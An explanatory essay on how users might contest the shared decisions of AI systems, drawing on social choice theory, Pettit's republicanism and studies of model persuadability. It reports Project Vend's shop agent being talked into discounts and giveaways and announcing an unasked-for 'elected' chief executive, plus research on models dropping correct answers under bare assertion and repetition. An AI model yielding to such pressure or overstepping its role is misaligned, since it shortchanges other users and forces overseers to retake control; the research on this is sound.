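# How users can contest the collective decisions of a shared AI system: argument, petitions, voting and bidding

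## One AI system, many users, and goods they share

A shared AI system is a single system whose decisions apply to many users at once. Examples include a chatbot that a company trains on one set of rules for millions of users, and the software a city uses to time its traffic lights. The provider, meaning the company, public body or cooperative that runs the system, can change what it does, but a single user generally cannot. Users who dislike a decision have to change it together or get the provider to change it. Arguing, signing petitions, voting and bidding for an outcome are the recognised ways to do this, and all are much older than AI.

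Many choices about an AI assistant don't raise this problem, because each user can make them alone. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the defaults and hard rules in the document that sets out how the company's models should behave. Users can override the defaults, which cover matters such as tone, depth and format. For example, someone who asks the assistant for a mocking "roast" will generally get one, despite a default policy against abuse. Hard rules bind every user and developer, and most are prohibitions, such as the one on helping to make a bomb.

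Users can each choose their own defaults, but a hard rule applies to everyone, so two users who want different hard rules can't both get their way. No personal setting could help a user who thinks a hard rule is too lax, because that user is worried about what the assistant will do for other people.

### Goods that come in one version for everybody

Economists sort goods by two tests. A good is non-rival if one person's use of it leaves as much as before for everyone else, and non-excludable if the supplier has no practical way to keep anyone from using it. A flood siren passes both tests, which makes it a public good. A subscription television channel is non-rival, because another viewer takes nothing away from the others, but the broadcaster can cut off anyone who stops paying. Economists call this a club good. A chatbot's rulebook is also a club good, since the company can close an account.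 The term "shared good" covers both kinds and means anything the system supplies to all its users together, so that one user's version cannot differ from another's.

Being able to leave gives people some influence, because a provider that fears losing members has some reason to listen. An unhappy club member can quit, but a resident can hardly opt out of the town's flood siren without moving house. Even where quitting is possible, it doesn't by itself change the rule for everyone who stays.

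In an imaginary town of 10,000 residents, the council runs an AI system with 100 units of computing time a month. It divides them among three services open to all: 40 units for flood forecasts, 35 for bus timetables that adjust to traffic, and 25 for tutoring. The forecasts and timetables come close to pure public goods. Tutoring fits less well, because the council could require a login and one pupil's session may slow down another's on the evening before an exam. But the town's total allocation to tutoring is still common to all residents, so it cannot be 40 units for one resident and 25 for the neighbours.

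Unlike the services, the computing time is entirely rival, so a unit used for forecasts cannot also be used for tutoring. A parent can ask the tutor for slower explanations without affecting anyone else, but ten more units for tutoring would have to come from the forecasts or the buses, so other residents have a legitimate interest in that decision.

Most existing legal and ethical work on challenging AI concerns individual decisions. A resident whom an AI system refuses a parking permit, for example, may have a right to an explanation or an appeal. The split of 40, 35 and 25 is not a decision about any one resident. *The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction. It proposes a collective right to shape a system's objectives, data practices and acceptable risks, and contrasts this with narrower rights to information or redress. It defends the collective right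 on the ground that AI has become infrastructure, with a broad effect on society, an essential role in daily life and a need for collective management. Including the need for collective management comes close to assuming the conclusion. The town's case for a collective say requires only that residents share the services and disagree about them.

### Three kinds of decision

One resident may not want the town to use the system at all. Another may accept its use but object to the rules its developers trained it on. A third may accept both but want next month's units used differently. These disputes are separate and come up at different times.

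*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) lists eight decision points at which such disputes can arise: authorising a use of AI, data, labels, model architecture, training objectives, fine-tuning, the decision to deploy, and the system's behaviour once it is running. The paper comes from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's conflicting preferences into one decision.

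The question of **whether to use the system** comes up twice, at the initial authorisation and at the final decision on deployment. A yes-or-no vote is possible, but Bachmann and colleagues concentrate on conditional consent, in which people agree beforehand on what the finished system must achieve. For example, the town might require the forecasts to catch a minimum share of floods. Bachmann and colleagues suggest choosing the measures by multi-winner voting, which picks a fixed number of options from a longer list, and setting the required level by procedures based on the median, the middle value of the numbers people name. If five residents ask for 80, 85, 90, 90 and 95 per cent, the median is 90, and it stays at 90 if the most demanding resident asks for 100 instead. They also want a separate authorisation for each use, so that consent to flood forecasting would not cover policing, because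 organisations often repurpose AI systems.

Few residents have opinions about the technical choices developers make when training a shared AI system, so Bachmann and colleagues suggest asking about related matters on which people do have opinions. People can say what share of the training data should come from each kind of source, even though nobody will judge individual data points. Similarly, many people care how much energy a model architecture consumes, though few could choose one. Bachmann and colleagues concede that developers can easily cite technical constraints to disregard public opinion. As one remedy, they consider letting the public rule out unacceptable architectures without picking the winner. Fine-tuning, the later training that adjusts a model's conduct, is more accessible. Some developers train a model on a written list of principles, a "constitution", and choosing that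 list amounts to a multi-winner election in which the candidates are values. Developers have made a few attempts to let the public contribute to such lists.

Bachmann and colleagues are pessimistic about collective decisions while a system is running, because complex procedures typically take too long. They conclude that people have to settle general principles in advance. That is right for single outputs, but the town has weeks to argue about its next monthly budget of 100 units, and could hold a ballot on it. If the river is rising at three in the morning and forecasts need 60 units, there is no time for a ballot, so the residents need a standing rule. The rule might be that the town may move up to 20 units from other services to forecasts, and must return them the following month.

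Early decisions also limit later ones. Training data limits what a system can produce, so residents who control only the monthly split may be unable to get a tutor that works in their language, whatever split they choose.

### What a user can send: four channels

Bachmann and colleagues offer a compact way to write all this down. Let *X* be the situation the system faces and *P*₁ to *P*ₙ what each of *n* people has submitted about the outcome they want. The system is then a function *f* that produces an outcome *Y*:

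*f*(*X*, *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ) = *Y*

Many present systems are just *f*(*X*), because they take no such input or ignore it. A system that ignores everybody treats everybody equally, so it passes the standard test of equal treatment, which social choice theorists call anonymity. A useful channel has to pass harder tests. The participation test requires that taking part never leave a person worse off than staying away. As a practical check, the paper also proposes comparing the outcome with people's input to the outcome without it. If everyone prefers the outcome without it, the system is using the input badly.

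It is harder to make a series of decisions fair than a single one. Suppose a quarter of the town's residents depend on the buses and lose every monthly vote for a year to the same majority. Each vote may be fair on its own, but the bus riders still get nothing. Under the proportional standard that Bachmann and colleagues describe, a group of that size should be able to influence at least a quarter of the decisions, or three of the twelve.

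The paper leaves open what form each *P* takes, and that is where the four channels differ.

- **Argument** transmits reasons. A resident might point out that a broken river gauge has been feeding the forecasts bad data since March. One good reason can be enough, however few people give it, but somebody has to judge whether it is good, and usually that is the provider.
- **A petition** transmits a number, the count of people who object to one stated thing. If 1,200 residents sign a demand for five more units of tutoring, the council learns that the complaint is widespread. It does not learn how much the signatories care, or how many of the other 8,800 disagree.
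- **A vote** transmits preferences among set options, in its fuller forms as a ranking. A resident could put a tutoring-heavy budget above the present one and the present one above a flood-heavy one. Opponents count as well as supporters, but a plain ranking shows nothing about how strongly anyone feels.
- **A bid** transmits willingness to pay, in money or in credits that the provider hands out. A resident who gives up a whole month's credits for ten units of tutoring shows that the matter is important to them. When the bids are in money, they also reflect how much money each bidder has.

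A determined minority can also capture any of these channels, and insincere participants can manipulate them. Bachmann and colleagues give an example that partly illustrates the problem. A chatbot advises school pupils on degree programmes, and eight of the ten parties submitting preferences are educational institutions that each want a prominent place in the answer.

### Who decides now, and who wants a say

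In that formal model, the company that controls the system is separate from the *n* people. It chooses *f*, and so decides whether anyone else's input matters.

OpenAI says that anyone at the company can propose a change to its Model Spec, and that a group drawn from several departments approves the final text. Outsiders can comment, but their comments are advisory. The company reports that it has made many changes in response to public feedback, including through deliberate efforts to gather "democratic inputs". *Our principles*, by its chief executive (Altman, 2026), says that key decisions about AI should come from democratic processes and should not be "just made by AI labs". OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) likewise includes the public among those who should shape AI's future, but neither document gives users a vote on the Model Spec.

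Mushkani and colleagues adapt Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of citizen participation" into a scale for such arrangements. On the lowest tier, people are consumers who can at most fill in a survey. On the next, private organisations take in limited feedback within structures they own. OpenAI's procedure seems to fit there.

The concentration goes beyond one company. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that industry produced more than 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2025. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, complains that a handful of executives and officials settle the important questions in private. Austin's evidence includes a voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026, and a standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up with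 their own money. The companies modelled it on the US securities industry's self-regulator but, unlike that body, it would not answer to a government agency. Both pieces are opinion articles, but the arrangements they describe do leave the decisions to industry and a few executives and officials.

Public wishes are harder to establish than advocates suggest, because most polls are about regulation. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten US adults think it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in February and March 2026 that 65 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. People can hold either view without wanting to vote on a chatbot's rules.

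A September 2026 poll came closer to the question. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports that Democratic and Republican voters agreed that the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide AI's future. That wording makes "the public" the more attractive answer. The poll's sponsor, Who Decides, also had an interest in the result. It is a non-profit that had raised $10 million to campaign on AI policy, according to Gioino (2026) in *Give the American people a say in how AI develops*. The same 1,502 voters ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about.

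Other survey results are more mixed. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) appears to show the opposite, but the questions were asked during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over military use. Respondents may have been supporting a company's right to restrain the military more than its right to govern users. In a Fox News poll of registered voters that Balara (2026) reported, 54 per cent gave the tech industry a great deal of responsibility for addressing AI and 51 per cent gave it to the federal government, so some must have wanted both. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 US adults in spring 2025 whom they would trust most to manage advanced AI, from a list that did not include the users themselves. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose an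 institution, more than half picked a partnership, either between countries or between government and business.

Pew Research Center's *Many Americans don’t think they have a say whether AI is used* found in June 2026 that 53 per cent of US adults felt they had little or no say over whether their healthcare provider uses AI, and that 63 per cent wanted more say. These figures concern patients' own care, which is closer to a personal setting than to a shared rule.

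The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that runs international surveys on AI, asked 1,103 people in 69 countries how they wanted community decisions to be made. Only 3.7 per cent wanted an AI to decide for them, and only 8.4 per cent wanted another person to. About half preferred to decide for themselves with an AI that helps them understand the issues. When asked to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8 per cent still said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. The sample was young and online, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the gap between 4 and 50 per cent is large enough to remain after substantial correction. Asked what keeps people from having a say in community decisions, 48.7 per cent said a main reason was that their view would not change anything.

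## What it means to contest a decision, to capture it and to manipulate it

To contest a decision is to challenge it through a channel that can lead the provider to reconsider or change it. There must be a decision, someone responsible for it, and some chance of success. Residents of the imaginary town who dislike the split of 40, 35 and 25 units contest it if they demand that the council reconsider. Complaining to friends, filling in the council's next survey or hiring a private tutor would not count.

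*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) defines contesting in much the same way. The study covers 43 disputes over AI in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable company or authority, which excludes manifestos and general online discussion. It also distinguishes contesting from evasion. British students contested the algorithm that graded their A-level exams by campaigning against it, and they forced its withdrawal. Someone who hides their face from a facial-recognition camera may defeat the system temporarily, but they aren't contesting it because they haven't asked anyone to change it.

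### Consulting, appealing and leaving

People are consulted before a decision and contest it afterwards. The philosopher Philip Pettit has built a theory of democracy partly on this difference. In *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004), he compares elected representatives to a newspaper's authors and citizens to its editors. Editors can reject or amend an article. Authors who expect this censor themselves, and editors share responsibility for whatever they let through. Editors also issue guidelines in advance, which prevents some arguments. Consultation similarly reduces the need for challenges but can't replace them, because some effects of a decision only show once it is in force.

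A resident who appeals over a parking permit contests only their own case, and winning doesn't change the rule. Enough individual complaints, combined with other pressure, can still bring down a rule. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, cite Australia's "robodebt" scheme, which used automated calculations to claim debts from people on welfare. Direct complaints, a social media campaign, press coverage, class actions, an ombudsman and several public inquiries together exposed it as unlawful.

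In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman named two ways members can respond when an organisation is getting worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it from inside, which he called voice. Contesting a decision is a form of voice. When a customer leaves, the provider knows it has lost them but not why. Hirschman also saw that exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to go. If the town's most demanding parents all hire private tutors, the council loses its best critics and the public tutor may get worse.

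### Why the powerless need a right to challenge

Pettit's case for contesting decisions starts from an account of freedom. The first four steps below come from *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* (Pettit, 2019), and the last two come from the 2004 article.

1. People are unfree if somebody else can interfere at will in their basic choices, even if that person never does.
2. A state has this kind of power over its citizens unless something checks it.
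3. Good results and good rulers do not remove the power.
4. The workable check is for citizens to share equally in controlling what the state does.
5. Elections supply only part of that control.
6. Citizens must therefore also be able to challenge particular decisions, with some prospect of success.

The slave of a kind master illustrates the opening claim, because he may do as he likes only for as long as the master allows it. A kind dictator is in the master's position, and so is a virtuous one, who could still become corrupt or have a weak moment. Pettit even considers a state run by a robot that has no will of its own and does whatever citizens wish, but doubts that any robot could keep up with changes in technology and in people's sense of their interests. The argument doesn't depend on this guess about engineering, because even with a perfect robot, people would need some way to ask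 whether to keep it. Otherwise later generations would live under the will of whoever installed it.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, reaches a similar conclusion without the moral theory. Abiri calls power legitimate when the people under it widely believe it is rightful, and argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could fail this test. Social media companies gave people far more ways to publish and organise, but people still revolted over who had put the companies in charge.

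Pettit argues for shared control by ruling out the alternatives. Unanimous consent to every law is impossible, and majority rule subjects the outvoted to the majority's will. Some argue that people who are free to leave a country consent by staying. Pettit gives two replies: no other country has to admit them, and if every country dominated its members, people could choose only which country dominated them. The first reply barely applies to a chatbot, since rival companies readily accept its users. The second applies if all the leading companies write their rules without involving users.

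Elections are good at finding policies that people want, because candidates compete to propose them. They are worse at stopping policies that seem to serve everyone but benefit only a majority or a few insiders. The town's bus riders, who lose every monthly vote, need somewhere to argue that the budget can't be justified by reasons that everyone accepts as relevant. Pettit insists that the body hearing this argument must be separate from the one that made the decision.

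*Non-domination and Political Institutions* (Silva, 2015) explains that Pettit wants more than a weak right to complain. He wants popular influence to be individualised, unconditional and efficacious. It is individualised if each citizen has equal access to it, and unconditional if it doesn't depend on officials' goodwill. It is efficacious if people who lose can put the result down to bad luck and not to somebody's power over them. OpenAI's invitation to comment on its Model Spec is not unconditional, because the company could withdraw it at any time.

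Pettit was writing about states and basic liberties, so his argument applies better to some uses of AI than to others. It supports a right to challenge a council's flood forecasts, which residents can't opt out of, much more than a right to challenge a chatbot's policy on rude jokes.

### The advantage of being organised

A right to challenge may mostly help people who already have money and organisation. Bagg, in *Democracy and the Dispersion of Power*, recounts evidence from US political scientists that such minorities often defeat much larger groups. Pettit accepts the economist Mancur Olson's explanation, which is that people are more likely to act when each of them has more at stake. Suppose a new split of computing time would be worth £1 a month to each of 9,900 residents and would cost the other 100 residents £50 each. The gains would total £9,900 and the losses £5,000. But each of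 the 100 has a good reason to spend an evening fighting the change, and hardly any of the others would spend an evening defending it for £1.

Silva reports that the political theorists Richard Bellamy and John McCormick both raise another difficulty. A challenge succeeds only if a judge or an expert accepts it, and neither theorist trusts judges or experts to be impartial. Bellamy points out that judges and central bankers disagree among themselves and often settle matters by majority vote, like the politicians they are supposed to correct.

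To counter lobbying, Pettit (2004) proposes polling a random sample of about 300 people after they have studied and discussed the issue, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin introduced. In the town, the 100 opponents could expect about three of the 300 places, however well organised they were. Pettit (2024) adds that independent bodies, such as non-governmental organisations, inspectorates and citizen assemblies, can protest on behalf of citizens who don't do so themselves. Both ideas help people who lack the time to organise, but lobbyists can still put pressure on whoever chooses the sample's question and briefing papers, and they can lobby a permanent inspectorate repeatedly.

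I find a comparison in Cohen and Suzor more convincing.

Cohen and Suzor observe that where technology companies have no formal procedure for outside groups, those groups have often had to rely on personal contacts or public scandal, and companies have listened more to groups that bring in revenue. Organised groups therefore keep their influence when a formal channel is abolished, but they exercise it through private routes that other people can neither see nor use. The objection still shows that opening a channel and waiting for people to come is not enough.

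### Why the law mostly protects individuals

Some laws let people contest automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where the law permits such a decision, that person can usually give their view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Brazil's data protection law lets people request a review.

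Work on these rights adds practical detail that Pettit's theory lacks. Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts on the regulation and design of AI for *Two Means to an End Goal*. They treat explanation as a condition of contesting, since people can hardly challenge a decision they don't understand. Abiri wants an impartial review, on a published timetable, with remedies that correct the rule as well as the outcome.

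Existing rights fall short when users want to correct the rule. These rights grew out of data protection and due process, so they cover decisions about a particular person but not decisions like the town's monthly split. Suing as a group is difficult too. As Cohen and Suzor explain, claimants need a recognised legal wrong and proof of who caused it, and some courts also require a concrete injury or assess damages person by person. Low expected damages discourage lawyers from taking these cases. Easier access to the courts would achieve little by itself, because judges can enforce only the limits on AI that are already in law.

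The disputes that Pi and colleagues collected show the same division. Individuals usually complained or sued over their own losses, while public-interest groups took up harms that were spread across many people or hard to attribute.

### Five ways for a channel to fail

Suppose the town leaves its budget to three delegates, who choose by majority vote between a flood-heavy, a bus-heavy and a tutoring-heavy plan.

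| Delegate | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Floods | Buses | Tutoring |
| Ben | Buses | Tutoring | Floods |
| Cat | Tutoring | Floods | Buses |

If all three vote honestly, floods beat buses, buses beat tutoring, and tutoring beats floods, each time by two votes to one. A chair who wants the flood-heavy plan can put buses against tutoring first and then put the winner, buses, against floods. A chair who prefers tutoring can start with floods against buses. Agenda control means fixing a result by choosing which options people decide on, or in what order. The simpler way to do this is to leave an option out. According to Cohen and Suzor, companies often consult the public on a user interface or a specific policy, but seldom on what to build.

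Under the first chair's agenda, Ben gets floods, his last choice. If he votes for tutoring in the opening round, tutoring wins that round and then beats floods, so he gets his second choice. This would be strategic manipulation, which means getting a better result by misreporting one's preference or belief. A rule is strategyproof if no single participant can gain this way. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that few voting rules are strategyproof.

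Cat could make tutoring win both rounds by registering two extra delegates who don't exist. This is a false-identity attack, or Sybil attack, in which one actor poses as several people.

Ben could also pay Ann to back the buses against floods in the final round. Everyone involved is a real person with one vote, but Ben would then control two. This is collusion, which means coordination by real participants to gain influence that the rule was not meant to give them. It would not be collusion if Ben persuaded Ann that the buses mattered more.

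A small interest captures a channel when it gains lasting control of it at the expense of the other users. If an insurance company chose the chair every year, and the chair always arranged for floods to win, the company would have captured the budget, even if no delegate had lied or taken a bribe. One bad result isn't capture, and neither is a large majority that keeps winning, even if that is unfair to the bus riders.

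The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. An identity check would remove Cat's invented delegates but wouldn't affect Ben's payment to Ann. A strategyproof rule wouldn't stop a chair from leaving the best plan off the ballot.

### Four hard cases

Suppose 10,000 real people send a provider the same template letter, and each of them has read it and agrees with it. No identities or reports are false. How much the letters should count depends on the channel. In a petition, they are 10,000 objections, and a provider that deletes 9,999 as duplicates has miscounted. If the channel is for arguments, they count as one, because repeating an argument doesn't make it stronger. Officials who handle mass comments on proposed regulations have faced this problem for years.

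A company might pay an organiser to find people who sincerely object to a decision. Most campaigns need somebody to do this work, and Cohen and Suzor argue that coordination is not itself a problem but becomes one when it is unanticipated and hidden from scrutiny. This is ordinary campaigning if the organiser names the company, but it is astroturfing if the organiser presents the objectors as a spontaneous movement, even though every objector is sincere. Even if it discloses its role, a company that can afford an organiser every month may eventually capture the channel.

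**A user's AI agent drafts the objection.** People have long had help from friends and lawyers, and a user who reads the draft, agrees with it and sends it has made a genuine objection. If the agent files a complaint unasked because it infers that its user would probably object, a provider that counts the complaint is treating a prediction as a person's decision. A user who has the agent write under 50 names is carrying out a false-identity attack. Even when users are honest, a long, careful letter is now weaker evidence that its sender cares about the issue, because an agent can write one in seconds.

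**A persuasive argument rests on a false claim.** A resident convinces the council to move computing time away from flood forecasts by saying that a river gauge is broken, but engineers repaired it last month. This is strategic manipulation if the resident knew about the repair and an honest mistake if not. The town gets the same bad budget either way, and the council can't tell what the resident knew. It would do better to check the gauge than to investigate motives, and to reopen the decision if the claim turns out to be wrong.

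### Five tests for any channel

1. **Who counts?** A town can use its list of residents. A chatbot company has to decide whether to include people who don't use its product but live with the effects, and that group changes as new uses appear.
2. **What does influence cost, and who can afford it?** The price may be money, but it may also be time, expertise or a free evening. A channel that costs nothing to enter can still favour people who have staff to write their submissions.
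3. **Does a false report pay?** It matters how much a participant could gain and how much they would need to know about everyone else. Ben's false vote worked because he knew how Ann and Cat would vote.
4. **What can a coalition or a set of false identities gain?** One check is to compare the influence of one person with ten accounts to that of one person with a single account. Another is to ask what ten real people gain by making a deal that they couldn't gain by voting separately.
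5. **Must the provider answer, or obey?** A provider that must answer has to give reasons but can still refuse, so the result is advisory. A binding result is one that it must carry out. Democratic Audit's *Taking democracy seriously demands that we identify and address the danger* (2014) describes campaigners who won over Britain's House of Lords on a bill that they thought insensitive to many disabled people. The government used its majority in the House of Commons to pass the bill anyway, without having to respond to their arguments. Even a binding order needs somebody able to enforce it. Pi and colleagues note that the facial-recognition company Clearview AI did not comply with European privacy fines, and had no offices or assets in the European Union for regulators to seize.

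## Argument: changing the decision by giving reasons

Argument is the only channel in which a single user can deserve to win against everyone else. One good reason is enough, and repeating it adds nothing. An argument is equally strong whether a real or an invented resident makes it. The number of supporters, their money and any false identities should therefore make no difference.

This holds for reasons that the council can check, but not for testimony, because reports from separate witnesses add up. Suppose nobody can inspect the town's river gauge this week, the council puts the chance of a fault at one in ten (odds of 1 to 9), and a resident is four times as likely to report a fault if there is one than if there is none. One report raises the odds to 4 to 9, a probability of 31 per cent. Reports from three residents who each went and looked raise the odds to 64 to 9, or 88 per cent.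 But if two of the three copied the other, the probability should still be 31 per cent, so anyone who can pass off copies as separate observations can greatly influence the council's estimate.

A provider with millions of users would probably need an AI system to read their arguments. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) describes what the law requires of a judge weighing arguments. The judge must be open to persuasion, or the hearing is pointless, but a judge who simply sides with the most skilful advocate isn't really deciding the case. An AI judge would have to recognise copies of the same argument, separate people's reasons from how they express them, and keep a sound decision when someone pressures it to change.

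### A shop that customers could talk round

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the company's Claude Sonnet 3.7 model ran a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop lost money. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers' messages. Customers talked it into issuing numerous discount codes, and others then used those discounts to get their own prices reduced. It also gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. One Anthropic employee questioned the point of a 25 per cent staff discount when 99 per cent of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

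In the second phase, described in Anthropic's follow-up report on *Project Vend* (2025), the company switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It also let Claudius see what each item had cost and required it to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic counts these procedures among the most useful changes, and losing weeks largely disappeared.

The company also gave Claudius an AI manager. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. Pettit wanted a separate body to hear challenges, and a second copy of the model that made the decision would be only nominally separate.

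In one episode, staff were voting on a name for the manager, and an employee told Claudius that a whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg". Claudius accepted this without evidence. It then announced that Mihir, the colleague who had suggested the name, was the elected chief executive of the business, and the people running the experiment had to take back control.

Anthropic later let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try the shop. According to the newspaper, as quoted in NextDraft's *Bottom of the News*, Claudius gave away nearly all its stock within days, including a PlayStation 5 that somebody had persuaded it to buy for "marketing purposes".

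Argument also worked as it should at least once. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both AI systems were ready to go ahead. Another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, which anybody could check, and the manager cancelled the plan.

Many of these customers were trying to trick the shop for fun, the models are now old, and Anthropic had added no special defences. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful made them too generous. Fewer people would try to trick a town's system for fun, but those who argued with it seriously would have more at stake. Anthropic paid for the free tungsten cube, but if a town's system gave one persuasive resident extra computing time, residents who weren't in the conversation would get less.

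### Copies, rewordings and agreed stories

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) tested whether language models mistake copies for confirmation by showing four models 80 false claims about invented people. The models knew nothing about these people, so their only evidence was the supplied news reports. They saw either one report or three identical reports attributed to different outlets. In a further version, a note explained that all the reports were reprints of a single story.

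| Model | False claims accepted: one report | Three copies | Three copies with the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The increase from one report to three was statistically significant only for two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, and both accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note but overreacted. It had accepted 64 per cent of the claims on a single report, but it rejected all of them when told that three reports had one source, and it rejected true claims in the same way. A provider that labels a mass campaign as duplicated could therefore cause a model to reject a good argument along with the copies. Stronger models than these four now exist and may do better.

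In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), Schuster, Gautam and Markert gave 13 models two conflicting claims, one from a government agency and the other from a social media user. The models generally favoured the agency. When the user's claim appeared twice, with no new source, all 13 favoured the user. When a single copy was attributed to two users, the models mostly stayed with the agency, so repeating the text had more effect than adding supporters. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped only partly. Retraining one small model reduced the bias by up to 79 per cent. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most of the models it tested gave exact repetitions much less weight, so the weakness isn't universal.

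A simple remedy is to show the AI each argument only once. *DOCKET* (2026), a test of AI feedback on proposed US regulations, groups near-identical public comments before analysing them. Metales and colleagues tried something similar on 15,084 real news articles into which they had inserted claims. When phi4 received every copy, it accepted at least 57 per cent of the copied false claims. When it received one report from each group of copies, it accepted 9 per cent, and its acceptance of true claims fell by only 2.4 percentage points.

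Rewording makes copying harder to detect. Software that compared the texts recognised 92 per cent of lightly edited copies, but none of the 200 articles that a language model had reworded. A method that compared names, dates and figures caught 91 per cent of those rewrites, or 74 per cent when they included invented details. It caught only 17 per cent of the articles in which journalists had reworked the same source in the ordinary way. If ten people agree on a false story about the gauge and each write it up separately, there is no copying to find. Metales and colleagues describe this kind of collusion as an open problem.

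### Wording, persistence and checkable claims

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, asked eight models multiple-choice questions and then challenged their answers. A rebuttal with full reasoning changed the answer 56 per cent of the time. A formal request to consider an alternative answer, with no reasoning, changed it 24 per cent of the time. The bare assertion "The answer should be C" changed it 84.5 per cent of the time, and made the models abandon 76 per cent of their correct answers.

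The models judged better outside the conversation, when they saw both answers side by side. They switched less often, and more of their switches were improvements. Kim and Khashabi found that the share of wrong answers the models corrected exceeded the share of right answers they abandoned by 24.6 percentage points in the side-by-side comparison and by 17.1 for the bare assertion. A provider could apply this by collecting arguments in writing and comparing them together, so that users can't haggle with the system as Claudius's customers did.

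Even without social pressure, models can be argued out of correct answers. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) showed models a coherent argument for a wrong option after they had answered correctly. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the seven models abandoned between 17.5 and 97.3 per cent of their correct answers. The average was 21 per cent for elementary mathematics and 81 per cent for questions about moral disputes. The experiment didn't include good arguments against wrong answers, so it can't show whether the steadier models could tell good arguments from bad ones or simply resisted both.

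Results for newer models depend heavily on whether the claim can be checked. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) put 200 questions to eight current models, also without step-by-step reasoning, and pressed each model three times to accept a particular answer. The models ended up endorsing it in 1.3 per cent of conversations about established facts and 29.7 per cent of those about hard logic puzzles. Emotional appeals and fallacies worked no better than plain repetition. When two of the models were retested with reasoning at its maximum, their concessions on the hard puzzles fell from 19.2 and 12.5 per cent to zero. A false claim about the gauge's records might therefore fail to persuade a current model that has the records and time to examine them.

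The split of 40, 35 and 25 units can't be checked against a correct answer. On questions of this kind, Yang and colleagues found that models endorsed the user's side in 13.1 per cent of conversations about contested policies, but in 77 per cent of those about personal choices. They attribute the lower figure to training that keeps models neutral on politics. A chatbot can stay neutral by declining to take a side, but a system that has to divide 100 units can't decline, so the town can take little reassurance from the lower figure.

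Users can also sway a model by persisting. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that models became more likely to adopt a user's view over ten rounds of rebuttal, especially when the rebuttals were highly personal. Repeated questioning doesn't work even as a crude check for errors. In *Not One Belief* (2026), challenges that offered no new answer made models drop correct answers but didn't make them fix wrong ones.

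Some of this yielding resembles weighing evidence sensibly. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models followed false claims far more often when the claims came from an apparently credible source than when they were only the user's belief, and more often still when the source's stated record was more accurate. A careful human reader would do the same, but would also want to know whether the source had really made the claim, since anyone can type "the hydrology institute has found". Submitted text can also contain hidden instructions to the AI, so the system must treat everything users send as material to assess, not as commands.

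AI systems may be much less likely than human officials to depart from a rule for personal benefit. *GAIN* (2026) compared people and models when they could follow a rule, depart from it or refer the matter to someone else. When departing from the rule brought a personal benefit, people did so 20 per cent of the time, up from 11 per cent without pressure. For leading models such as GPT-5, the figure was at most 4 per cent. A company that wants to influence the town's system might therefore do better to spend its money on a well-tested argument than on something like a bribe.

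### Drafting a statement for the whole group

Users can also argue among themselves and send the provider a joint position. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine takes over the work of a human mediator in such discussions. Its name comes from Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who tied the legitimacy of decisions to a free exchange of reasons. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented it in 2024 in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. A group of residents could use it to decide whether flood forecasts should be able to borrow computing time from tutoring:

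1. Each member privately writes an opinion.
2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts several statements that the whole group might accept.
3. A second model predicts, from each member's opinion, how that member would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects a winner.
5. The members read the winning draft and write criticisms of it.
6. The language model uses the criticisms to draft revised statements, and the system ranks these in the same way and returns the new winner.

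In experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Participants' views often moved closer together. The successful statements incorporated dissenting criticisms without overriding the majority position. The findings also held in a virtual assembly with a representative sample of the British population.

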